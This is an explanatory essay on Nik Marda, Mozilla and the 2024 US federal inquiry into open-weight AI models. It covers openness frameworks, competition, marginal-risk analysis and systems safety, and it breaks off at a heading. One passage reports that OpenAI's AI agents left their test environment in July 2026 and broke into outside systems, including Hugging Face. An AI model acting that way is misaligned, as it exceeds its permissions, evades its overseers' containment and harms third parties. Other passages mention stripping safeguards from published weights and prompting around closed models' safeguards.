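# Nik Marda's case for open-weight AI models in US policy

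## Nik Marda and the 2024 federal inquiry into open-weight models

Nik Marda, a technology policy specialist, worked at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in 2024. The US government was then deciding how to treat AI models that anyone can download. President Biden had raised the question in an October 2023 executive order, and in February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment. Mozilla replied that openness in AI serves competition, research and accountability, and warned against hasty restrictions. Marda wrote one of the documents behind that case and co-wrote others, while colleagues and coalition partners wrote the rest.

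### Marda's career

Before joining Mozilla, Marda served in the Biden-Harris administration at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as chief of staff of its technology division and as a policy adviser in the National AI Initiative Office, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography page, *Nik Marda*. There he chaired the committee developing the government's AI strategy. He holds a master's degree in computer science and a bachelor's in political science, both from Stanford. The Social Science Research Council's older profile, *Nik Marda*, adds that he worked in the AI office on stronger guardrails for the use of AI, especially to protect civil and human rights, so he was not an opponent of regulation when he took up open models.

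Marda was technical lead for AI governance at Mozilla. He and four colleagues wrote *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024), a paper on openness, competition and accountability. It was published on 22 February, a week before the meeting at Columbia University that shaped much of Mozilla's later work. In September, he and Jasmine Sun set out Mozilla's idea of "public AI" in *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024). Marda told Tech Brew (2024) that Mozilla had seen "increased consolidation and closed-ness in the AI ecosystem", and that governments and non-profit labs were starting to build an alternative.

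Marda has since left Mozilla. The Social Science Research Council still lists him there, but the Knight First Amendment Institute describes him as an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern and Brown universities and the manager of a congressional campaign in southern Minnesota.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights and software to run them has a working copy of the model.

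With a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's servers, which receive the user's question and send back an answer. The company can log the exchange, refuse the request, close the account or replace the model at short notice. In comments on a draft federal guideline, Mozilla (2024) described open-weight models as something users download, modify and run locally, rather than as a service. The user's questions never have to leave their machine. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

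Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. Deleting the file from a website does not remove the copies people have already made. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find violators before it can enforce the licence.

Both sides of the policy dispute start from developers' loss of control over weights they have made public. In its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA warned that the lack of monitoring could make it easier to create non-consensual intimate images or run mass disinformation campaigns. It also asked whether there is any way to regain control of public weights, and how costly and reliable it would be. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, told NTIA that the same lack of monitoring appeals to users with medical records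 to protect, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

### Open weights and open source AI

Open-weight models are often marketed as "open source", but they are not the same, because a company can publish its weights while withholding the training code, disclosing nothing about the data and attaching a restrictive licence. The software analogy also fits badly. A programmer changes a conventional program by editing its source code, but Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, pointed out that for AI it is unclear whether the source is the training data, the weights, or several things together.

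The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998, spent two years on an equivalent for AI and released a draft on 22 August 2024. As Nover explained in *How open is open-source AI?*, the draft required developers to make source code and weights freely available and to give enough general information about the training data for others to recreate a similar model. They did not have to publish the dataset. The draft also required that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

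Mozilla endorsed this draft the same day, in *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* (2024). The post has three credited authors and appears on Mozilla's author pages for Nik Marda and Imo Udom. The three authors welcomed a clear line that developers and regulators could apply, but noted that a binary definition is only one of several approaches. Another treats openness as a gradient, so that each part of a system can be more or less open. They aimed to curb "openwashing", the promotion of models as open source when they are not, and called Meta's Llama 3 only "open-ish".

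The authors accepted a compromise on training data. They wrote that publishing full datasets can be difficult and that a stricter rule would have disqualified much development that is otherwise open. Mozilla said it was working separately to make open datasets more common. Some in the free software world were less accommodating. When the Open Source Initiative issued version 1.0 of the definition in late October, Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that software freedom advocates had feared this moment for decades. Stefano Maffulli, the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, called the text a starting point for further work.

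Marda told PCMag that neither Meta's Llama 3.1 nor Google's Gemma would count as open source AI, as Tarantola reported in *A new definition of 'open source' could spell trouble for Big AI*. He said that many or most models from the large commercial developers would not count either. Euronews (2024) called Llama 3.1 "partially open source" because developers can download and customise it for free.

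The distinction between open-weight and open source models matters for the federal inquiry, which was about weights. NTIA listed Meta and Google among the developers that had released large public models. If their models are open-weight but not open source, publishing the weights alone does not provide the benefits that depend on seeing the code or the data, and one cannot defend open weights simply by citing the record of open source software.

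### The request for comment

In the executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order's definition covers models that are trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It also covers models that someone could easily turn into a model of this kind. That clause is especially relevant to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to modify it.

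NTIA published its request in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 and accepted public comments until 27 March. The request contained nine groups of questions. Some were about definitions, such as whether a model is "widely available" once 10,000 organisations have the weights, once a million do, or only when the developer posts them openly, and how long open models take to match closed ones. Others were about the risks of publishing weights, the benefits for competition, research and safety, and whether releasing code or data alongside the weights would change either. NTIA also asked about licences, the role that hosting sites such as Hugging Face should play, and voluntary or mandatory rules. One question was about the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and whether the computing power used to build a model is a useful long-term measure of its danger.

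The inquiry's framing was less hostile to openness than the term "dual-use" might suggest. NTIA described the possible benefits at length before turning to the risks. It also asked commenters to compare the risks of open weights with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, defined this "marginal risk" in its response as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies like search engines. Mozilla and its allies would press the government to base policy on marginal risk, which NTIA had already asked about.

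The inquiry drew 362 comments, by the Open Source Initiative's count. The Initiative's selection of responses from non-profits and companies leans heavily towards openness, as one would expect from an advocate, but large companies, including Google and Microsoft, also supported open models. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds based on model evaluations, but also worried that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market.

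### Mozilla's part in the replies

Mozilla was already making this argument before the inquiry began. In October 2023 its president, Mark Surman, drafted an open letter with Ayah Bdeir and Camille François that called openness an antidote for AI safety, not a poison. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to the Columbia Institute of Global Politics in *Openness as Antidote*. On 29 February 2024, three days after NTIA published its request, Mozilla and the institute held the Columbia Convening, which brought together over 40 experts from AI start-ups, larger companies, non-profit labs and civil society. According to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, they agreed that openness matters throughout the AI stack, meaning all the parts developers use to build a system, and not just in the model.

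On 25 March, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. The organisations ranged from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance to the market-oriented R Street Institute, and the academics included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Dawn Song.

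The signatories argued that open models bring significant benefits to society, from cheaper research to easier audits for discrimination, and that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. Where such a risk is well defined, they said, the government should choose a tailored remedy, such as enforcing civil rights or unfair trade law, over broad limits on publishing weights. They accepted that openness may sometimes make risks worse, and they asked for better measures of risk than computing power alone.

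Some of the signatories' evidence for the value of openness is weaker than it looks. They cited an estimate that open source software is worth more than $8 trillion and a finding that it forms part of 96% of commercial software. The second figure comes from an audit of 1,067 commercial codebases. More importantly, both figures are about conventional software and apply to downloadable weights only by analogy.

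Much of the letter's urgency came from the signatories' fear that another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would impose export controls on AI models. They suggested that such controls might violate the First Amendment, and cited two federal appeals rulings on encryption software from 1999 and 2000. One of those courts had since withdrawn its opinion. The other had protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Its ruling did not settle whether that reasoning extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no programmer can read in the same way.

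Mozilla (2024) put the message more forcefully in its blog post announcing the letter. It summarised the coalition's position as a call to focus "more on AI applications, not models", a broader principle than the signatories' plea for tailored remedies. It also accused prominent AI companies of using fears of misuse as cover for "a clear agenda to stifle competition". The other signatories had not signed on to that accusation, and the post offered no direct evidence of motive. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology expressed the shared view more carefully, saying that open models have rather clear benefits over closed ones but that it is not clear what risks they add.

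The letter names Bankston and Jennifer Hodges, Mozilla's head of US public policy, as its contacts. Marda is neither a contact nor a signatory.

Two days later, on deadline day, Mozilla filed its own, longer comments. According to Mozilla's summary, they began with the different dimensions of openness across the AI stack and the development process. Mozilla then argued that openness can spur competition and spread the gains from innovation, advance open science, and improve accountability and safety by letting outside researchers and regulators examine AI systems. It also argued that openness had been a key tenet of US leadership in technology, and that ill-conceived intervention could put leadership in AI at risk. Before filing, Mozilla had also promised to respond to claims of "unknown unknown" security risks, which are harms that published weights might enable but nobody has yet foreseen.

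Mozilla's submission was more cautious in tone than the blog. It called for "a careful balancing of benefits and risks" and warned that rash decisions could do "irreparable damage" to the open source AI ecosystem. Mozilla later quoted both passages in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*. Mozilla also wanted governments to promote and fund research. It made the submission as an institution, and nothing in it can be credited to Marda personally.

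Alongside the submission, Mozilla published *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* as a resource for the consultation and for later debates. Marda wrote the technical readout for developers, which maps the components of the AI stack and what opening each one could achieve. His colleague Udbhav Tiwari (2024) wrote the *Policy Readout* for policymakers, which includes a table of benefits and drawbacks and a list of recommendations. Reviewers, including Maffulli, contributed to both.

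Neither document is a statement of one person's views. Marda presents his document as an attempt to distil what participants discussed, and the Open Source Initiative, in *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI*, describes him as its editor. He chose and ordered the material, but a view he attributes to "participants" is not necessarily his own. Nor are the views in the fuller paper that followed in May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), necessarily his, since he is one of its 16 authors. The others include Surman, Maffulli and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

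## The benefits claimed for competition, research, transparency and security

In his technical readout, Marda listed the benefits of opening each part of an AI system. He did not list the risks, though he warned that opening some parts may carry them. He offered no measurements. Most of the evidence for or against his claims comes from what happened to open models over the next two years.

### How the readout describes openness

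Marda listed three ways to describe openness: a gradient, a score, and a binary test like the Open Source Initiative's. The gradient by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman has six levels, from fully closed, through access over the internet, to downloadable and fully open. Stanford researchers scored developers on 100 indicators of transparency.

The choice between a scoring system and a binary test affects who gets credit for openness. A developer can make up for secret training data with thorough documentation under a scoring system, but not under a binary test. EleutherAI criticized scores for a different reason, saying they can turn transparency into a goal in itself when it should serve accountability.

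Marda then divided the AI stack into three dimensions. The first is the artifacts: code, datasets, weights and guardrails such as content filters. The second is documentation, which includes test results, research papers and descriptions of the data. The third is distribution, meaning the licence, the rules for users and the way the developer releases the model. A developer can publish each component, withhold it, or share it only with approved researchers. The components also break down further. "Data", for instance, covers the text for initial training, the examples for fine-tuning, the human preferences that shape the model's answers and the questions that test it.

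Some benefits arise only when a developer opens several parts of a model together. Marda gives the example of reproducing research, which may require code, data and weights. A second team that has only the weights can rerun the finished model but cannot repeat the training that produced it. If the team has the code but no data, it has nothing to train on. If it has the code and data but not the weights, it can train a new model but cannot compare it with the original.

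### Research and transparency

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model rates job applications lower when the applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group. She can use a paid interface to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the ratings. This audit is useful, but the provider controls the model, and Basdevant and colleagues pointed out that some providers withdraw older versions. If the version she tested is withdrawn, another team may be unable to repeat her test.

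If she can download the weights, she can keep that exact version and test it again in five years. She can also record the numbers the model computes internally as it reads each application, look for activity that varies with the name, suppress it and see whether the rating changes. Marda lists this kind of work, known as mechanistic interpretability, among the research that needs access to a model's internals. She can fine-tune a copy on balanced examples and measure whether the bias shrinks. Closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but they give customers less control over it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) noted in *Open-Access AI* that OpenAI restricts what customers may use for fine-tuning and requires them to put the data on its servers.

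She cannot learn from the weights where the bias came from. To find out, she would need to search the training data for the documents responsible, remove them, retrain the model and compare. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders cannot see that data to check.

Researchers have done such work on Olmo, a language model from the non-profit Ai2, which published the full training data and intermediate versions saved during training. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), they inserted new information into the data and tracked when the model memorised and forgot it. This experiment would be impossible with only the finished weights.

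Few developers go as far as Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI. Mozilla's chart, however, lists the ten points of the Initiative's older software definition, which does not mention training data. Outside those 16 releases, Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. But Olmo comes from a non-profit and the Swiss model from a public body, and the commercial developers behind the most capable open models have not followed them.

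Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, associates open weights with the question "Can I run this?" and open source with whether one can trust the model, improve it and build on it. His first question is too narrow, since the researcher in the example did much more than run the model. He is right, though, that transparency about how a model behaves differs from transparency about how its developer made it, and most open releases provide only the former.

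### From the readout to the 2026 article

Basdevant and 15 colleagues, Marda among them, reworked the readout's scheme in May 2024, mainly by separating the model from the system around it. The model consists of datasets, code and weights. The system adds the computing infrastructure and the product that people use. They treated documentation, licences and safeguards as attributes that developers can attach at any level, whereas Marda had listed safeguards as artifacts, alongside code and weights. Under the new scheme, a company can run an open-weight model behind a secret content filter, so the model may count as open even if the chatbot does not.

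The 16 authors deliberately set no minimum standard. They compared their scheme with the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which does rank models. Its lowest class requires developers to release only the components needed to use a model, and its highest requires them to release every component under an open licence.

François and her co-authors published a new version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. They again described the parts of the stack and declined to list requirements. One co-author explained in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* that a system can have open weights but closed data, and that its safety depends on deployment, moderation and governance as well as on the model. The Columbia Institute of Global Politics also named LeCun as an author. Neither Mozilla's announcement nor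 Columbia's mentions Marda, so only the 2024 version can safely be credited to him.

Other scholars have moved towards similar language. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) proposed the term "open spectrum AI" because "open source AI" hides how much the systems differ.

The focus on systems complicates simple claims about weights, including those made by defenders of open weights. If a model's harms depend on the system around it, so do its benefits. Published weights are of little use to a hospital that has no hardware to run them and no staff to maintain them.

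### Competition and the browser precedent

Surman, Marda and colleagues set out the competition argument in February 2024. They said the leading AI companies had stopped publishing papers and started selling access to their models, while large technology companies had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic to control the field and strengthen their own cloud businesses. They argued that open models would give everyone else a common resource. A start-up could adapt a published model without paying to train its own, and it could switch hosting companies and keep the same model. Mozilla made the same argument in the joint letter and its submission to NTIA.

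The authors cited the browser market as a precedent. In the late 1990s Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers. Mozilla responded with Firefox, an open source browser that, they wrote, brought competition and raised privacy and security standards across the industry. This is Mozilla's account of its own history, and it still repeats it. In the 2026 survey Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that "the same play is running again, one layer up".

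The analogy has two weak points. First, programmers could write a rival browser on ordinary computers, but Surman and colleagues themselves reported that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of chips costing as much as $30,000 each. Second, Google develops Chromium as open source, and Brave and Microsoft's Edge are now repackaged versions of it. Nobel and colleagues argue that Chromium has given Google outsized control over how the web develops. Browser history therefore supports both the claim that an open product can break a monopoly and the claim that a dominant company can use one to extend its influence.

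Open models have nevertheless become serious competitors. In its September 2026 survey, Mozilla reported the gap as of 1 September on several measures:

| Measure | Gap between the best open and closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3 points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price |
| Same index, against Anthropic's Fable 5 | 2 points behind, at 30% of the price |
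| Epoch Capabilities Index | 5 points; the average gap is 8 points, or about four months |
| Mozilla's calculation from METR's data on task length | about 4.4 months |

These figures describe only one point in time. Closed developers have released stronger models since September, and Mozilla says the gap resets with every release cycle. The gap has not narrowed steadily either. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告*, reported the figures in Mozilla's July edition, which came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. On that measure, the gap fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 0.5% that August, and open models matched closed ones for a time after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025. By March 2026, the gap had widened again to 3.3%.

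Mozilla has an interest in these results. It put $30 million into Mozilla.ai, a start-up working on open models, and invests in other companies in the field. Most of the headline measurements come from outside organisations, but Mozilla acknowledges that vendors ran most of the tests behind its comparison of particular skills. It also published findings that do not help its case. In its survey with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often named infrastructure costs as a challenge (27%), while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Closed models also kept a clear lead in expert professional work and in finding facts scattered through very long documents.

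Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. The count leaves out everyone who goes directly to ChatGPT or another provider, so it is weak evidence about the whole market, but it does show that developers who can switch easily often choose open models.

Seven of those eight models were built in China. In 2024, Surman and colleagues said that models from EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reflected open source values better than Meta's. The competition they wanted now comes largely from Chinese AI companies, and much less from the non-profits and small developers they hoped to help.

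The effect of openness on prices is harder to measure. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months. Better chips and more efficient methods would have cut prices anyway, and no one has separated their effect from that of competition from open models.

### Security and the "many eyes" argument

Surman and colleagues also argued that openness makes AI safer. They quoted Mozilla's 2023 open letter, whose signatories wrote that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". The idea comes from open source software, where programmers say that bugs are easier to find and fix when many people can inspect the code. The wider industry still compares open models to open source software. Dozens of technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),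 a joint letter that opens with the history of open source software and its role in the internet and US military systems.

Scrutiny of source code leads to repairs through a well-understood process. A programmer reads the code, finds the faulty line, works out why it fails and proposes a correction. The project's maintainers check and merge it, and everyone who updates gets the fix.

Thousands of people can probe an open-weight model at once and publish the flaws they find. They can also test how well its safety training holds up, which Marda counted among the benefits of releasing safety-trained weights. Fixing flaws is harder, because a model has no faulty line of code to read. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently propose an improvement without predicting its effect on the rest of the model, which would require experiments with the training data. Outsiders can fine-tune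 their own copy, but the original developer has no routine way to merge their work. Basdevant and colleagues mentioned projects that are trying to create one, with contributors submitting patches to a model's weights. Even then, people who had already downloaded the flawed version would have to choose to replace it.

An example in Surman and colleagues' own paper shows that public scrutiny can expose a flaw, as promised, without obliging anyone to fix it. When the French company Mistral released its 7B model in September 2023, researchers quickly found that it lacked content filters and would give instructions for making bombs. Mistral's founder replied that safety was the responsibility of those who build applications, not of the company that made the model.

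The comparison holds much better for the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that load the weights and serve answers, because people can read and patch that source code like any other.

An incident in July 2026 supports a different security argument, that defenders benefit from having a capable model they control. OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, where developers share models. According to the Columbia Institute of Global Politics, Hugging Face could not assess and contain the breach with closed American models, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. This is good evidence for the argument, but it is only one case, and it does not show that public scrutiny had made the Chinese model more secure. Attackers can download the same model, and published weights also make its safeguards easier to remove,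 which is the main security argument against releasing weights.

### Whether open weights disperse power

Nobel and colleagues accept that open weights make it cheaper to build products, but they object that the original developer still controls how the model evolves. A programmer unhappy with an open source project can fork it, copying the code and developing it in a new direction. Apple built Darwin, the basis of macOS, from other people's open source code. The three authors argue that weights alone do not permit a true fork, because changing a model's architecture or retraining it takes the original data. No outside engineer could have turned Llama 2 into a competitor to Llama 3, so Meta kept control of Llama's future. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

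The best reply is that customers who cannot fork a model can still switch to another. Meta controlled Llama's successors, but it could not stop other companies from training and publishing better models, which they did without Llama's data. Switching also limits what a supplier can charge. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Anyone using a DeepSeek model with published weights could run it themselves or find another host, while customers of a closed provider facing the same increase would have had to pay it or move to a different model.

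That reply depends on several well-funded companies continuing to publish models. If they stopped, users would keep the models they had, but those would soon fall behind, and no one else could develop them further without the missing data.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a broader objection in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), a series of interviews published before that year's AI summit in India, where she discusses the term "open-source AI". She bases her case on an earlier *Nature* paper she wrote with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West. West recalled in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that they had argued "open" AI is not very open in practice. Even with published weights, developers reveal almost nothing about their data, a few technology giants hold the computing power, and research itself is becoming less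 open.

People on Mozilla's side had already conceded much of the point. Surman and colleagues wrote that corporate interests can capture open source, and that transparent models "will never get off the ground" if only the richest companies can afford the chips. They wanted governments to pay for public computing power, an idea Mozilla later built into its Public AI proposal. Basdevant and colleagues said that openness does not necessarily fix the concentration of access and influence in wealthy labs.

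Whittaker underrates the difference between training a model and using one. Only a few companies train frontier models, but running a good model no longer requires a data centre. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. A university or mid-sized company can afford the server, and many individuals can afford the chip. They gain real independence in how they use AI, but they have no say in how the next model is made.

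Even that independence may not reach the public. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that the open source movement set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. Surman and colleagues had promised users "agency", meaning control over their own experience of technology. Most people will never download a model. They will use open-weight models through products run by companies that decide what users can see and change.

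## Replies to the claim that open weights raise misuse and catastrophic risk

The main worry about open weights is that someone will use a model effectively to do harm. Mozilla and its allies replied that critics must show how much danger a published model adds to what already exists. They also argued that harm depends on how people build and use whole systems, so controlling the model is often the wrong remedy. Both replies address common, moderate harms better than they address a rare catastrophe.

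### The case against releasing weights

Withers (2024) made this case to the federal inquiry in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, submitted on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. His starting point was that a developer cannot monitor or recall published weights, and that people who download them can generally remove the safeguards. Safety training offers little defence because it mostly teaches a model to refuse and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

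Further training can also give a model new skills. Withers worried that hostile states could train a downloaded model on their private collections of hacking exploits. He also thought the comparison with open source software was limited, because publishing code helps protect users from its flaws, while the user of a powerful AI model may be the threat.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The analysis also acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including for AISI's own research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence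 of safety.

Closed models are not secure either, since users can use prompts to get around their safeguards. But a closed provider that discovers a mistake can correct it for everyone the same day, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. An open release also reaches the few people who might try to make a pathogen or shut down a hospital network. If one of them succeeded and killed thousands, cheaper software and better research would not make up for the deaths. On this view, the developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing it.

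### The marginal-risk reply

The signatories of the coalition's joint letter put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and asked them for evidence of marginal risk. The fullest method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Basdevant and colleagues, Marda among them, summarised it in their paper on openness. It has six steps, shown here for email scams:

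1. Identify the threat: who would attack, how, and with what resources. A small criminal group might use a model to write personalised scam emails.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters, which can catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, after allowing for those defences.
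5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to one earlier study in each of seven areas: email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. According to Stanford HAI, the seventh, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, showed added risks that existing defences did not satisfactorily address.

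That result covers only seven papers available in early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues did not find that six dangers were small. They said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient on its own to show added risk.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the added risk from software that finds security holes automatically to be low, because attackers already had such tools, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and patch the holes first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

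Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake intimate images. People had long made fakes with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts produce sexual images of a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. It was too late to stop the general models from spreading, so they recommended acting against versions built for abuse and against the sites that distribute the images. Their finding shows that the marginal-risk method can count against open models.

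On biological weapons, they noted that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. They cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information an attacker would need. They added that access to information might not be a major barrier to such attacks, and that stronger interventions might be possible at later stages.

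Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It also does not cover unforeseen dangers, and they set aside scenarios in which AI itself takes over.

### When a small added probability matters

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the marginal-risk reply is strong and where it is weak. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that could help with both fraud and a biological attack. The expected extra harm is the added probability that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

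| | Fraud | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability of success per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Harm per success | $500 | $1 trillion |
| Expected extra harm per year | $500,000 | $1 billion |

The expected harm from biological attacks is 2,000 times greater, even though the model adds less to the chance that one succeeds and hardly anyone attempts one. On these figures, releasing the model would still make sense if it brought benefits worth $5 billion a year. If the added probability were 1 in 1,000 instead, the expected harm from biological attacks would be $10 billion, and releasing the model would no longer make sense.

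Researchers would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart. Even if no one could succeed without the model, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a single success to be 95% confident that the chance of success with it was below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can run such trials with real weapons, so researchers test safer steps and infer the rest. Banks might well notice a thousand extra frauds a year, but an extra biological risk of this size would probably leave no trace until an attack succeeded.

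The lack of evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about fraud but much less so about pandemics. However, someone could use the same arithmetic to argue against a biology textbook, by guessing a tiny probability of disaster and multiplying it by a trillion dollars. Kapoor and colleagues are right that critics must say what risk a model adds beyond textbooks and search engines, but an added risk that nobody has measured isn't necessarily zero.

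### Safety as a property of the whole system

The second reply is that tight control of models is not the only protection against society-wide harm. Mozilla argued this in September 2024, in comments on draft guidance about misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, and called the opposite view "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology.

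Mozilla asked NIST to define "gradients of access", ranging from using a model in a chat window to being able to train it, see its weights and download it, and to describe the risks at each level. Mozilla also wanted lighter requirements for small projects, and admitted that this might add some risk. It objected that NIST's draft assumed a single company was in control, whereas the original developer of an open model can't see what others do with it.

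The gradient is a sensible tool, but it does not necessarily favour openness. Mozilla left NIST to specify the risks, and the step from online access to download is the one nobody can reverse. A regulator could accept the gradient and still conclude that a dangerous model should be available only through a chat window. Developers' lack of control, which Mozilla points out, is a good reason not to hold them responsible for every later use, but it is also the critics' reason for caution before release.

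Marda took up the broader question with Mulligan and Wang in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described "model-centric governance", which tries to reduce harm by testing models, adding safeguards to them or limiting access to their weights. Critics say it is ineffective and hinders innovation. The three authors found many of these critiques "compelling", but wrote that their goal "isn't to settle this debate but to structure it". The essay suggests that Marda sympathizes with the critics, but it does not reject controls on weights.

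They distinguished a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities concentrated on the levees that had failed and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a government that looks only at a model's capabilities may miss cheaper or more effective ways to protect people. The authors wanted policymakers to map the whole system behind a harm, bring in outside experts, and make the organisations that deploy AI assess the risks of particular uses.

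The approach suits their main case study, image-based sexual abuse, because hosting sites, social networks, police and schools can all reduce the harm after someone has published a model. It helps less against an attacker who runs a model on his own computer, because he is the deployer and will not assess his own risks. Levees also still matter in the levee example, since a city below sea level needs a working levee as well as good public services.

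François, Péran and colleagues, including Marda, reported in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) on a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia held in San Francisco in November 2024. They wrote that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models, and surveyed open tools for developers, such as filters that screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers. They argued that the debate over openness had concentrated on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, such as medical transcription software that invents treatments.

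This work is useful, but it addresses a different problem. François and colleagues focused mainly on unintentional harm and misuse by people with little skill. They largely left out experienced, motivated adversaries and acknowledged that this left important risks unaddressed. An attacker who downloads a model will leave out the filter that a hospital could install, however good it is.

### NTIA's warning about late evidence

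NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted the marginal-risk approach and found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It also warned that, without better research and monitoring, evidence of capabilities that would justify restrictions "might arise only after AI models with those capabilities" exist, whether closed or open.

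The marginal-risk reply does not address this warning. If a government waits for proof of added harm, people may have copied the model thousands of times before the proof arrives. The systems view favours better public health and stronger computer security, which would help whenever the evidence came, but only if they were in place in time.

A partial answer is that the most capable models have so far been closed, so governments can look for dangerous abilities in them and prepare before open models catch up. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, though in its tests of hacking ability the lag had shrunk to between four and seven months. Developers can also test a model before they publish it, assuming that someone will try to misuse it.

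### Biological risk and OpenAI's worst-case test

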